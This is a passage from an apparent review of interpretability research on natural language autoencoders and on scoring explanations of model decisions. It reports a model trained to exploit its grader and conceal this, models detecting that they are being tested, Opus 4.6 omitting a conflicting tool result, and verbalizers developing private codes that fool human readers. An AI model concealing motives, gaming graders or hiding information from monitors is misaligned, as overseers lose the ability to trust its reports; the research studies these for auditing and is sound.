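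The other failure the researchers expected was repeating the input, and this happens to a limited extent. Explanations sometimes quote sentences from the original text word for word, but the verbalizer can't copy everything because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) saw more copying when they gave the verbalizer the activations from twelve consecutive tokens instead of one. The longest run of copied tokens averaged 11.2, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the twelve-token NLA. A verbalizer could therefore get much of a good score just by quoting. People can read quotations easily, but an auditor learns nothing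 from them that wasn't already in the transcript.

### False claims

Explanations contain many claims about the original text that people can check. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and judged whether the text supported them. It found false claims at a rate that Fraser-Taliente's group calls substantial, and that rate stayed roughly flat during training.

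The texts supported broad claims about themes more often than specific claims about details. For example, one broad claim was that a text about Korean historical records concerned the records of the Joseon dynasty. A claim that it mentioned a figure named Jungjong was more specific, and an alleged quotation was more specific still. Most of the false details were related to the subject, such as a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of that dynasty that the text did not name.

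Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the reconstructor did use some false claims, since deleting a false claim related to the subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim. For example, a claim that names the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty apparently still gives the reconstructor some information about the activation. These results are averages, and the pattern is noisy for single explanations.

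Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, advises people to read explanations for their themes rather than rely on single claims. The researchers also trust a claim more when it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. Reading for themes means treating a name or a quotation as standing for the kind of thing the text contains. Someone who has not learned this convention will take the name literally, and nothing in the wording indicates that they shouldn't.

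It is less clear whether reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente's group considers this less likely because the rate of false claims stayed flat. If they are right, most false claims would be mistakes rather than drift, and may come from the warm start, where the verbalizer learns to write specific details that it may not be able to read from a single activation. In Lek and colleagues' runs, however, unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. They also judged that between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

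The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. Lek's group counted a claim against an explanation if the source text didn't support it, even when the text didn't contradict it. The group also used smaller target models and a different model as judge. Their percentages probably overstate how many claims are outright false, but this doesn't explain why the rate rose in their runs and not in Anthropic's.

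### What the explanations can be used for

NLA explanations also became more informative during training, although the reward wasn't based on this either. Fraser-Taliente's group used five tasks in which a model reads an explanation and has to infer something about the original text or the target model's behaviour. In one, the target model has seen about 30 quiz questions with one option marked in each, and the reader has to tell from the explanation whether the marked options are right or wrong. Scores rose on all five tasks for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on classification for Opus 4.6. The NLA for Opus had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs is more useful.

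Lek and colleagues used a stricter test with a reader from another company's family of models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They made pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the reader who lent the book. After the warm start, the reader typically gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability with the explanation for the right text as with the explanation for the other text. After a few hundred rounds of reinforcement learning, it gave the correct answer about three to eleven times as much. DeepSeek had no part in training the verbalizer but could use much of what it had learned to write, which is strong evidence that the improvement is not entirely private to the verbalizer and the model it was trained with.

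But longer training doesn't improve everything. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve NLAs for the small model Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds. Every measure improved in the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became worse at revealing the period in which a passage of prose was written and at naming a plausible method behind an answer to a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information helps little with reconstruction, so text that helps more replaces it. Explanations can therefore lose information an auditor wants without becoming garbled or changing their meaning.

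The researchers also tested whether edited explanations have the expected effects. In the explanation for the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added a scaled version of the difference between the two outputs to Opus's real activation at the end of the first line. Opus then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd.

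In a second experiment, a system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applying the difference made Opus give odd numbers much more often. The setup was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through the public version of the model.

Both experiments give some evidence that words kept their ordinary meanings. The researchers chose their edits by the ordinary English meaning of the words, and the reconstructor translated these edits into changes that affected the target model in the expected direction. If "mouse" or "penalty" had acquired a private meaning between the two models, the edits should have failed. The evidence covers only a handful of common words, whose meanings should in theory be the most stable.

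It also doesn't settle what the explanations are about. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiments show a causal link between the activation and the choice of number, but not that the activation encodes a belief about rewards. The same edit would have the same effect if the activation were instead a representation of the instructions or a leaning toward a certain output.

Their objection matters more for the most prominent use of NLAs, detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested. According to Anthropic, explanations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and on less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only registers an artificial prompt or the usual format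 of a benchmark would produce the same pattern. An auditor who reads "this is a safety evaluation context" will probably take it to mean that the model believes it is being tested. If the reconstructor only gets from the phrase that the text looks like a benchmark, the auditor has misread it, and neither FVE nor the paraphrase test would reveal the mistake.

In the auditing experiment, a Claude model acting as auditor used the explanations to look for the motive behind another model's odd behaviour. Anthropic had trained that other model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the model that graded it, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to conceal this. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

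### Chalnev's version

Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same method a couple of months earlier, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, but was much less satisfied with the result. Chalnev's writer and reader, both adapted from Qwen3-8B, go through a supervised warm-up and then 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty toward the original model. The reward is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and it reached about 0.8. For vectors of length 1, that corresponds to a squared distance of 0.4, as in the first row of the reconstruction table above.

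The text was specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but it was often wrong. In a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the structure of the scene but changed the people and objects, much as Anthropic's NLA named the wrong chronicle. A wrong description can still identify the right activation because it only has to fit that activation better than the other 999, and few of those will involve a woman giving away counted objects.

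Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, simple classifiers each trained directly on activations to answer one question. GPT-5 answered the same questions from the descriptions.

| Question about the original text | Probe | GPT-5 reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it positive or negative? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person described a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
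| Which of two languages is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The descriptions were nearly as good as the probe for identifying the broad topic but useless for identifying the language, probably because the model writing them had trained only on English text. Adding other languages to the training data raised accuracy on language to 78.5%. The descriptions also left out information that the activation contained. On simple sums with two-digit answers, they never gave the right answer, although a probe could read the answer's first digit from the same activation every time.

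Chalnev concludes that the descriptions are mostly guesses about the surrounding text. The reward does not favour text that explains the activation over text that puts the reader into a similar state, and the reader is a copy of the model that produced the activation. The difference from Anthropic's results may come partly from the warm start. Chalnev's writer was first trained to predict nearby words and answer questions, and it later wrote guesses at nearby words, while Anthropic's verbalizer was first trained to write analyses of what a model would be thinking about, and it continued to write analyses. Chalnev suspects that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever habit the writer starts with. If so, the analytical tone of an NLA explanation is not evidence that it describes the model's thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* investigates this question by altering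 the warm start.

### Who read the explanations

Models did almost all of the reading in these experiments.

| Measurement | Reader or judge | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's five prediction tasks | Model graders | |
| Hidden coding | The NLA's own reconstructor | |
| Writing quality | A model grader | The researchers' impression agreed |
| False claims | Claude Haiku 4.5 | |
| Suspicion of being tested | A model grader | Two researchers graded 186 explanations and agreed with it on 97% |
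| Auditing game | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 as grader | Two researchers graded 22 reports to tune the grader |
| Chalnev's classification tasks | GPT-5 | |
| Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations | Mostly Claude Opus 4.8 | |
| Lek and colleagues' evaluations | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | |

The 97% agreement shows that people and a model sort explanations into the same two categories, but not whether either understands the explanations correctly. None of these experiments measured human comprehension, for instance by asking people to predict the target model's behaviour from its explanations, so there is no figure for how much the decline in writing quality affects it.

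The best sign that people can use the explanations comes from an audit of an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Researchers read the explanations for recurring themes and noticed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and even before the prompt contained any plausible cue. They guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and when they searched the training data, they found such examples.

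## Audits of explanations that passed the reconstruction test

Three experiments published in 2026 tested how much false text an NLA can write and still score well on reconstruction. All three used NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and one also used artificial models whose activations had known contents.

### False warm starts

Two researchers used Anthropic's training code and changed only the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start. Their ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 after training on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's, which reached 0.75.

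They first made every description end with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a view that nobody would attribute to Qwen. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds, probably because explanations are limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that never changes uses some of them without helping the reconstructor.

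They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list of retailers to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 rounds, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage. By the end of training only 2 in 1,000 did, and neither was admiring. So training removes a prejudice introduced in the warm start, at least when it is useless for reconstruction.

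False statements lasted much longer. The researchers told Claude to identify what mattered in each text and then write something related but entirely untrue. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE on Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
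| FVE of the whole NLA, after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true of the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true of the text, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false warm start almost caught up with the other NLA on reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still untrue of the text. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 texts that neither NLA had trained on, and Denamganaï points out that the study doesn't address how valid such a judge is. However, the judge's errors would have to be very large to change the overall result.

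This result shows that the reward barely depends on whether an explanation is true. It doesn't show that training makes explanations false, because these were false from the start. In the ordinary run, which is better evidence on that question, the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds. Lek and colleagues saw a similar decline, but Anthropic found that the rate stayed flat. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was also far more accurate. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details, even though the NLA's FVE was only 0.61.

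Text with so little truth in it can rebuild an activation, possibly because the reconstruction depends mostly on the few true parts. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when everything else it wrote was false, and the last paragraph of an explanation is about that word. Removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. In a later trial, a warm start in which the verbalizer tried to quote the last 64 tokens of the text also led to 0.67. That verbalizer wrote loose imitations of the passage, usually with the wrong details but the right final token.

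The other possibility is that Claude's false statements varied with the text in a regular way and the reconstructor learned the pattern, which would make them a private code. For example, a false mention of Portuguese fishing villages would mislead a human reader, but the reconstructor might treat it as a sign of folk craft. To tell the two possibilities apart, one has to find out which claims the reconstructor uses.

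### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto audited a released NLA using explanations of ordinary web text. A language model changes only one claim in an explanation, replacing it with a false alternative, and the audit measures how much the reconstruction score drops when the reconstructor reads the altered version instead of the original. The score is 0 when the reconstruction is no closer to the right activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 when it is perfect. Unaltered explanations averaged 0.84.

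The audit covered 1,517 specific claims. Flipping a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of them. With a threshold of 0.02 the share was 4.2%, and with 0.10 it was 1.6%. These results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. One editing model that Dingeto tried made a clean edit only 68% of the time and otherwise tended to also rewrite the surrounding text, which made the reconstructor seem to rely on about seven times as many claims. The model used for the final figures made clean edits 99% of the time.

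The 2% figure is a lower bound. In a check using a topic known to be in the activation, the method detected it only 28% of the time. The method probably also misses some reliance on repeated facts, since flipping one mention leaves the others in place.

Although almost no single claim mattered, the content words as a group mattered enormously:

| Change to the whole explanation | Share of the score that remains |
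|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 4% |

The simplest reading is that many words in an explanation indicate the same general topic, so the reconstructor can do without any one of them but not all of them. This fits the idea that most of the false statements in the warm-start experiment were padding.

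Many of the details may be false because the verbalizer cannot recover the true ones from the activations. Linear probes that Dingeto fitted to the same activations recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

But verbalizers also leave out information that the activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* (Sood) describes an experiment in which two open models answered survey questions with and without pressure toward one answer, such as a fictional teacher from Ohio who prefers option C. A simple classifier given the NLA explanations scored at least 0.98 at identifying the model's answer, but only 0.58 to 0.60 at telling whether the pressure had changed it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.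 On one dataset, a probe on the activation scored 0.77 at detecting whether the answer had changed, compared with 0.58 for the explanations.

Sood also added to each explanation a sentence correctly stating whether the pressure had worked. The correct sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a sentence stating the opposite. The reconstruction test therefore did not reward the verbalizer for reporting the fact an auditor would most want to know.

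### Private codes where the truth is known

Explanations of activations from web text can't be checked against known answers, so Dingeto also built a sandbox where they can. Small networks learned to continue stories written to a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the first three blanks and before the last two, so it cannot contain the activity or the ending. Two language models of half a billion parameters each then learned to work with this activation, one (the verbalizer) to describe it and the other to rebuild it from the description. Their warm start used descriptions of whole stories, which taught the verbalizer to state all five facts, including the two that the activation could not contain.

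For one story, the verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, went on to paint, and found a shell. The explanation scored 0.94.

| Blank | True word | Word in the explanation | Drop in score when flipped | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, but the reconstructor barely uses it |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | Private code |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | Private code |
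| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | Private code |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | False and unused |

A person would learn one correct fact and four wrong ones from the sentence, and nothing in it looks odd. The reconstructor relies most on "paint", which describes an event that the network had not reached yet. Any word in that blank could be true of the activation only by luck, so the verbalizer loses nothing by using it to signal something else. The last two blanks have eight possible words each, which gives 64 combinations and can encode 6 bits.

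Codes like this appeared in all five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace. In the affected blanks, the share of claims the reconstructor relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

To check whether the codes were private, Dingeto trained an independent reader, a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's output. In the coded blanks, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% with the original reader to 8–23% with the independent one. True claims still mattered to the independent reader, which should have used them less too if it had simply been worse at the task. Another independent reader, trained on differently worded sentences, gave nearly the same results.

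This is the clearest demonstration so far that joint training can produce fluent, false explanations that only the trained reader can use. But the template makes it easy, because only five words vary between explanations, each chosen from a list of 8 to 20, and any information has to go in those words.

A further test, on the small pretrained model Pythia-160M, is closer to normal use. Its explanations listed words that had supposedly occurred in the recent text. At the most sensitive threshold, the reconstructor relied on 48% of the listed words, but only 6% had really occurred. Dingeto reports no swap of readers for this model, so some of the words that hadn't occurred may just be close enough to suggest the right topic. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the explained model rather than the NLA.

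### Identifying an activation and ruling out a false account

Denamganaï uses Lewis's signalling games to explain how an explanation can score highly and still contain false claims. In training, the reconstructor rebuilds one activation from one explanation. An auditor plays a different game, in which they must tell which of several possible accounts of the same activation is true. Training never rewards the verbalizer for ruling out a false account, so Denamganaï expected explanations to identify activations well but to be poor at telling true accounts from false ones.

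The experiment used a released NLA and 40 real conversations between users and chatbots. A person could not make enough comparisons, so the reconstructor replaced the auditor. It converted each candidate account into an activation, and the winning account was the one whose activation was closest to the real one.

| Rival to the verbalizer's own account | How often the verbalizer's account won |
|---|---|
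| An account of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same account with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| The same account with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

Guessing would give 50%. The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so it may be no better than guessing. When two or four claims were made false instead of one, the figure stayed between 56% and 64%.

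The reconstructor was more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim. In one conversation, the explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the rival explanation changed "trademark" to "copyright". Changes like this increased the reconstruction error, measured as the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and an explanation of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

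The 60.2% figure rests on the doubtful assumption that the verbalizer's own account is true. Denamganaï checked that the altered claim was absent from the conversation but did not check the original claim. If the original was also false, neither account should have beaten the other. Suppose, for illustration, that only a quarter of the claims had been true before they were altered, roughly the rate in Dingeto's sample, and that the reconstructor could only guess on the rest. Then 60.2% overall would mean about 91% on the claims that had been true, so checking the originals could greatly change how the figure is interpreted.

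The listener is also a model, which Denamganaï regards as a best case because the reconstructor shares any conventions the verbalizer has and has access to the real activation, which an auditor never does. But people would approach the task differently. Someone who has read "trademark" in the explanation will always reject "copyright", and will be right exactly as often as the explanation is. The 60.2% therefore measures how much the reconstruction score falls when a claim becomes false, not how well people would do. Dingeto measured something close to this by flipping claims, and both found that the score hardly falls.

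Denamganaï also tested whether a private dialect could explain the failure. A model not involved in the NLA's training paraphrased explanations, and the typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward an account of a different conversation, compared with 15.2% when the words were shuffled. About one paraphrase in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and a reader could not tell from the text which ones would.

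### Why the released systems show few codes

Dingeto found private codes in every standard sandbox run, but neither audit found much sign of them in a released NLA. This difference is partly due to the tests, since paraphrasing would not remove a code based on wrong facts. Replacing the original reader with an independent one is a much better test, but Dingeto ran it only in the sandbox.

The nearest equivalent for released systems is Anurin's work, which Denamganaï summarises. A reconstructor for one model could use explanations written for another, but its performance dropped by about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may therefore be specific to each pair of explanation writer and reconstructor, although differences between the underlying models could also contribute to the drop.

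The flipping results are stronger evidence against codes. A false word is a private code only if the reconstructor relies on it, and flipping detected reliance for about 2% of claims in the released NLA. Even if the test detected only 28% of real cases, as it did with the known topic, the share would be about 7.5%, far below the 53% or more in the sandbox's coded blanks. However, the test would not detect a code spread thinly over many words.

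Model size might explain the difference, since larger models have stronger ties to ordinary English, but no experiment has varied size alone. The Pythia result suggests that the problem can occur even when the model being explained is a real language model.

The warm start doesn't explain the difference well, because both systems had one. In the sandbox it may even have made the problem worse, by teaching the verbalizer to fill blanks with words it had no basis for. Claude's summaries probably have a milder version of this fault when they mention details that aren't in the activation.

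Anthropic's recipe includes a KL penalty, and Dingeto mentions none for the sandbox. But such a penalty might not have prevented these codes. If the verbalizer initially assigns equal probability to the twelve possible places, always writing "market" for a certain kind of activation adds only about 3.6 bits of KL divergence, and the sentence is still good English.

Dingeto attributes the difference to missing information. In the sandbox, the activation contains the facts and the verbalizer puts them into private wording, whereas in the released NLA the activation lacks most of the specific facts. This explains why so many details are false, but is less convincing as a reason why the reconstructor doesn't use them, because "paint" was useful in a blank where no true information was available.

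A likelier reason, though untested, is that free text offers easier ways to score well. A released verbalizer can convey the topic in dozens of ordinary words and quote the last few tokens, which together seem to account for most of the score. The sandbox template allows neither. If this is right, codes would become more useful once these easier methods stopped raising the score, for example in much longer training or under a tighter length limit.

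There is also direct evidence that released verbalizers can reveal hidden information in plain words. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied them, without further training, to three copies of each of four open models. Each copy had been trained to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. At positions where the text was identical for all three copies of a model, explanations contained the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The difference can only have come from the activations, and the secret words had their ordinary meanings in the explanations. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would still have to pick the word out from many false details.

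### Identifying is not explaining

Šekrst and Geld make an objection that would hold even if NLAs never developed a private code. They imagine an explanation which claims that an activation occurs with apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to locate the activation. The second claim describes what the activation does, but it affects the score only through how its words change the reconstruction. A claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would score just as well if its words produced the same reconstruction.

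True descriptions can have the same defect. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first helps explain why a model asked about Dallas is about to answer "Austin".

In Anthropic's deletion test, the reconstructor relied more on true claims than on false ones, which might suggest that it favours truth. Šekrst and Geld answer that every deleted claim was about the input text, not what the activation does. They also argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest.

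The best defence of NLAs is that careful users don't rely on the score or on single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and check them with other methods. In one of their cases, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced which internal features had influenced the answer, and the results supported this hypothesis. The explanations could be wrong in some details and still be useful, because they gave the researchers something to test.

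The audits support half of this defence. Themes are more often true than details, and the reconstructor mostly uses the general topic. Corroboration is harder, and Šekrst and Geld argue that it is available mainly for ordinary behaviour and missing for the cases that matter most, such as strategic deception or a model's belief that it is being tested. They seem right about beliefs, since nobody has an independent record of what a model believes. They are probably too pessimistic about hidden objectives, because an auditor can use a theme in the explanations to decide what to look for in training data or which new behavioural tests to run, as happened with the unexpected answers in Russian.

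Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and label the second kind as hypotheses until someone tests them. They suggest testing a claim as Anthropic did with the rabbit couplet, by editing it and steering the model with the result. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the reconstruction score does not support the claim. By Dingeto's count, almost all the specific claims about the text in the Qwen explanations would fail this check, before any steering.

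## Explanations of decisions, scored by simulators and students

An explanation of a decision is easier to check than a description of an activation, because anyone who can run the model can change its input and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan of €20,000, with the explanation that the applicant's income is too low for that amount. A reader should then expect the model to approve a much smaller loan, and the bank can test this by entering one.

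Under the simulatability criterion, an explanation is good if it helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict the decisions of the model being explained.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's decision on that same input. The explanation "the model refused the loan" lets the observer predict the decision perfectly but doesn't explain why the model made it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage and propose a score that controls for it.

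They could not simply throw out the leaking explanations, because good reasons usually point to a conclusion. They estimated that about 85% of the human-written explanations for a set of commonsense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97% of those for questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

Their simulator is T5, a small language model. It predicts each decision from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation counts as leaking if T5 gets the decision right from the explanation alone. The explanation's effect is +1 if T5 is right with both texts but wrong with the input alone, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) averages these effects within each group and then gives the two groups equal weight:

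LAS = ½ (average effect of leaking explanations + average effect of non-leaking explanations)

An invented example with 100 explanations shows the difference this makes.

| | Explanations | Change in the simulator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | +30 points |
| Not leaking | 10 | −5 points |
| Raw gain | 100 | 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 5 = +26.5 points |
| Adjusted score | 100 | (30 − 5) / 2 = +12.5 points |

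The raw gain doesn't show that these explanations are slightly misleading whenever they don't give the answer away. Something similar happened with one of the models that Hase's group tested on the sentence questions. Given that model's explanations, T5 predicted the model's answers correctly 93.7% of the time, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead. Human explanations scored +4.3.

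The drawback is that a few unusual explanations can determine half the score. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% count as much as all the others, so the score is noisy. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined.

### Tests that withhold the answer

A student can't exploit leakage if it doesn't see the explanations during testing. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare the student's task to predicting a university's admissions decisions. An applicant studies past applications, their outcomes and the committee's reasons, then predicts new decisions without seeing any reasons. The paper measures the value of explanations as the student's accuracy after studying with them minus its accuracy after studying without them.

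In their main experiment, Pruthi's group used a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with explanations that highlighted a tenth of the words in each review. To check that the test was hard to cheat, they included a deliberately empty explanation, which highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. Anyone who sees these highlights during the test can work out every answer from their position. But a student model that had studied 1,000 reviews with them, and then saw new reviews without highlights, matched the original model on only 82.8% of the new reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student that had studied without explanations. The figure was 93.9% with the best genuine method, which highlights the words that received the most weight in the model's attention mechanism.

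The test therefore does not reward a code that only carries the label. It could still reward text that only a machine can learn from. For example, an explanation that listed all the model's weights would earn a perfect score. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only formats that people can read. Their students also learn in a way that people don't, by adjusting their own attention to match the highlights.

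Another solution is to keep showing the explanation but change the question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it answered no.

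Chen's group calls this counterfactual simulatability and measures it in two ways. Precision is the share of new questions on which the model's answer matches the one its explanation implies, leaving out questions for which the explanation implies no answer. Generality is the variety of questions that the explanation covers, calculated as 1 minus their average similarity. On yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%. Explanations written before the answer, which could have shaped it, were no more precise than those written afterwards.

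The BLT explanation misleads people without any drift in language. Its words have their ordinary meanings, its claims about Morocco are reasonable, and nobody had trained GPT-4 against a simulator. Because the explanation is unfaithful, a model that reads it carefully will make the same wrong prediction as a person. A simulator's score can detect this kind of fault as long as the simulator interprets the text as people do.

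### How well model predictors stand in for people

Hase's group checked this by having three of the researchers take T5's place on 600 cases, using explanations from people and from one of the models. The table compares each explanation's effect on T5 with its effect on the researchers.

| Effect on T5 | Misled the researchers | No effect on the researchers | Helped the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
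| Misled T5 | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| No effect on T5 | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Helped T5 | 5 | 104 | 50 |

The rank correlation is only 0.29, so an explanation's effect on T5 is a weak guide to whether it will help a person. But most of the disagreement is harmless. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, 104 made no difference to the researchers, often because the researchers could already predict the answer from the input. Only five misled the researchers, and some of those may be noise, since different researchers made the predictions with and without the explanation. Ordinary explanations seem to rarely help the model while misleading people, which is the outcome that matters most here.

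Overall, people were better at predicting human answers and T5 was better at predicting the model's, with an average gap of 12.83 percentage points. Hase and colleagues call this pragmatic drift, a term they borrow from Lazaridou. But the result is better described as evidence that T5 is a poor proxy for people, because no writer in this comparison had trained against a simulator, so the gap was there from the start. T5 had also practised on the model's outputs, while the researchers had no practice.

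Larger models do better. Chen's group compared GPT-4's judgements of what an explanation implies with those of trained annotators, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Which of two replies people prefer | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

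GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the second task this standard is easy to meet, because the annotators often disagreed about what an explanation implied.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test in which GPT-4 predicts a model's answers. The questions describe unusual situations with no objectively right answer, on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring, so GPT-4 can't succeed just by knowing the subject. It sees ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, then estimates how likely the model is to answer yes to a new question that comes without an explanation. The error is the KL divergence between the estimated and actual probabilities.

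None of the four kinds of explanation reliably helped. For one of the two models under study, the average error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. GPT-4 can use explanations, however. When Mills's group replaced the model with a simple formula and described roughly how the formula worked, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving GPT-4 the exact weights lowered it to 0.16.

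Ten people then spent 40 hours each making the same predictions for a sample of 375 questions. Averaged over the sample, explanations made no clear difference to them either. But on hiring decisions, the model's own written reasons and lists of its most important words helped people, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people in almost every condition. Mills and colleagues infer that their test is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to count a useless one as useful. That seems right for explanations that nobody has optimized, but training a writer on GPT-4's success would reward text even if it helped only GPT-4.

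The student test has weaker support from human studies. Pruthi's group had 30 paid workers study 40 film reviews with highlights, then predict how the model had classified 20 more without them. The model had misclassified half of the reviews, so judging the sentiment correctly was not enough. Workers who had studied attention highlights were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for highlights from LIME, a popular method that did poorly with student models. Workers who had studied random highlights did best, at 75%. With so few workers in each group, none of the differences is statistically significant. The study therefore provides no evidence that the explanations that teach models best also teach people best, though a study this small could easily have missed a real effect.

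### Asking people what they think of an explanation

Approval is easier to collect than predictions, but it measures something else. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve a goal). The two can diverge. In Chen's data, the correlation between an explanation's precision and people's ratings of its plausibility was about 0.02. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because different people's ratings correlated at about 0.38.

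Crowd workers' ratings in Hase's study did not track the adjusted score either. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Training on such ratings would therefore encourage the leakage that the adjusted score is meant to remove. Chen and colleagues likewise doubt that training on human approval would make explanations more precise, and suggest training on a simulator's score instead.

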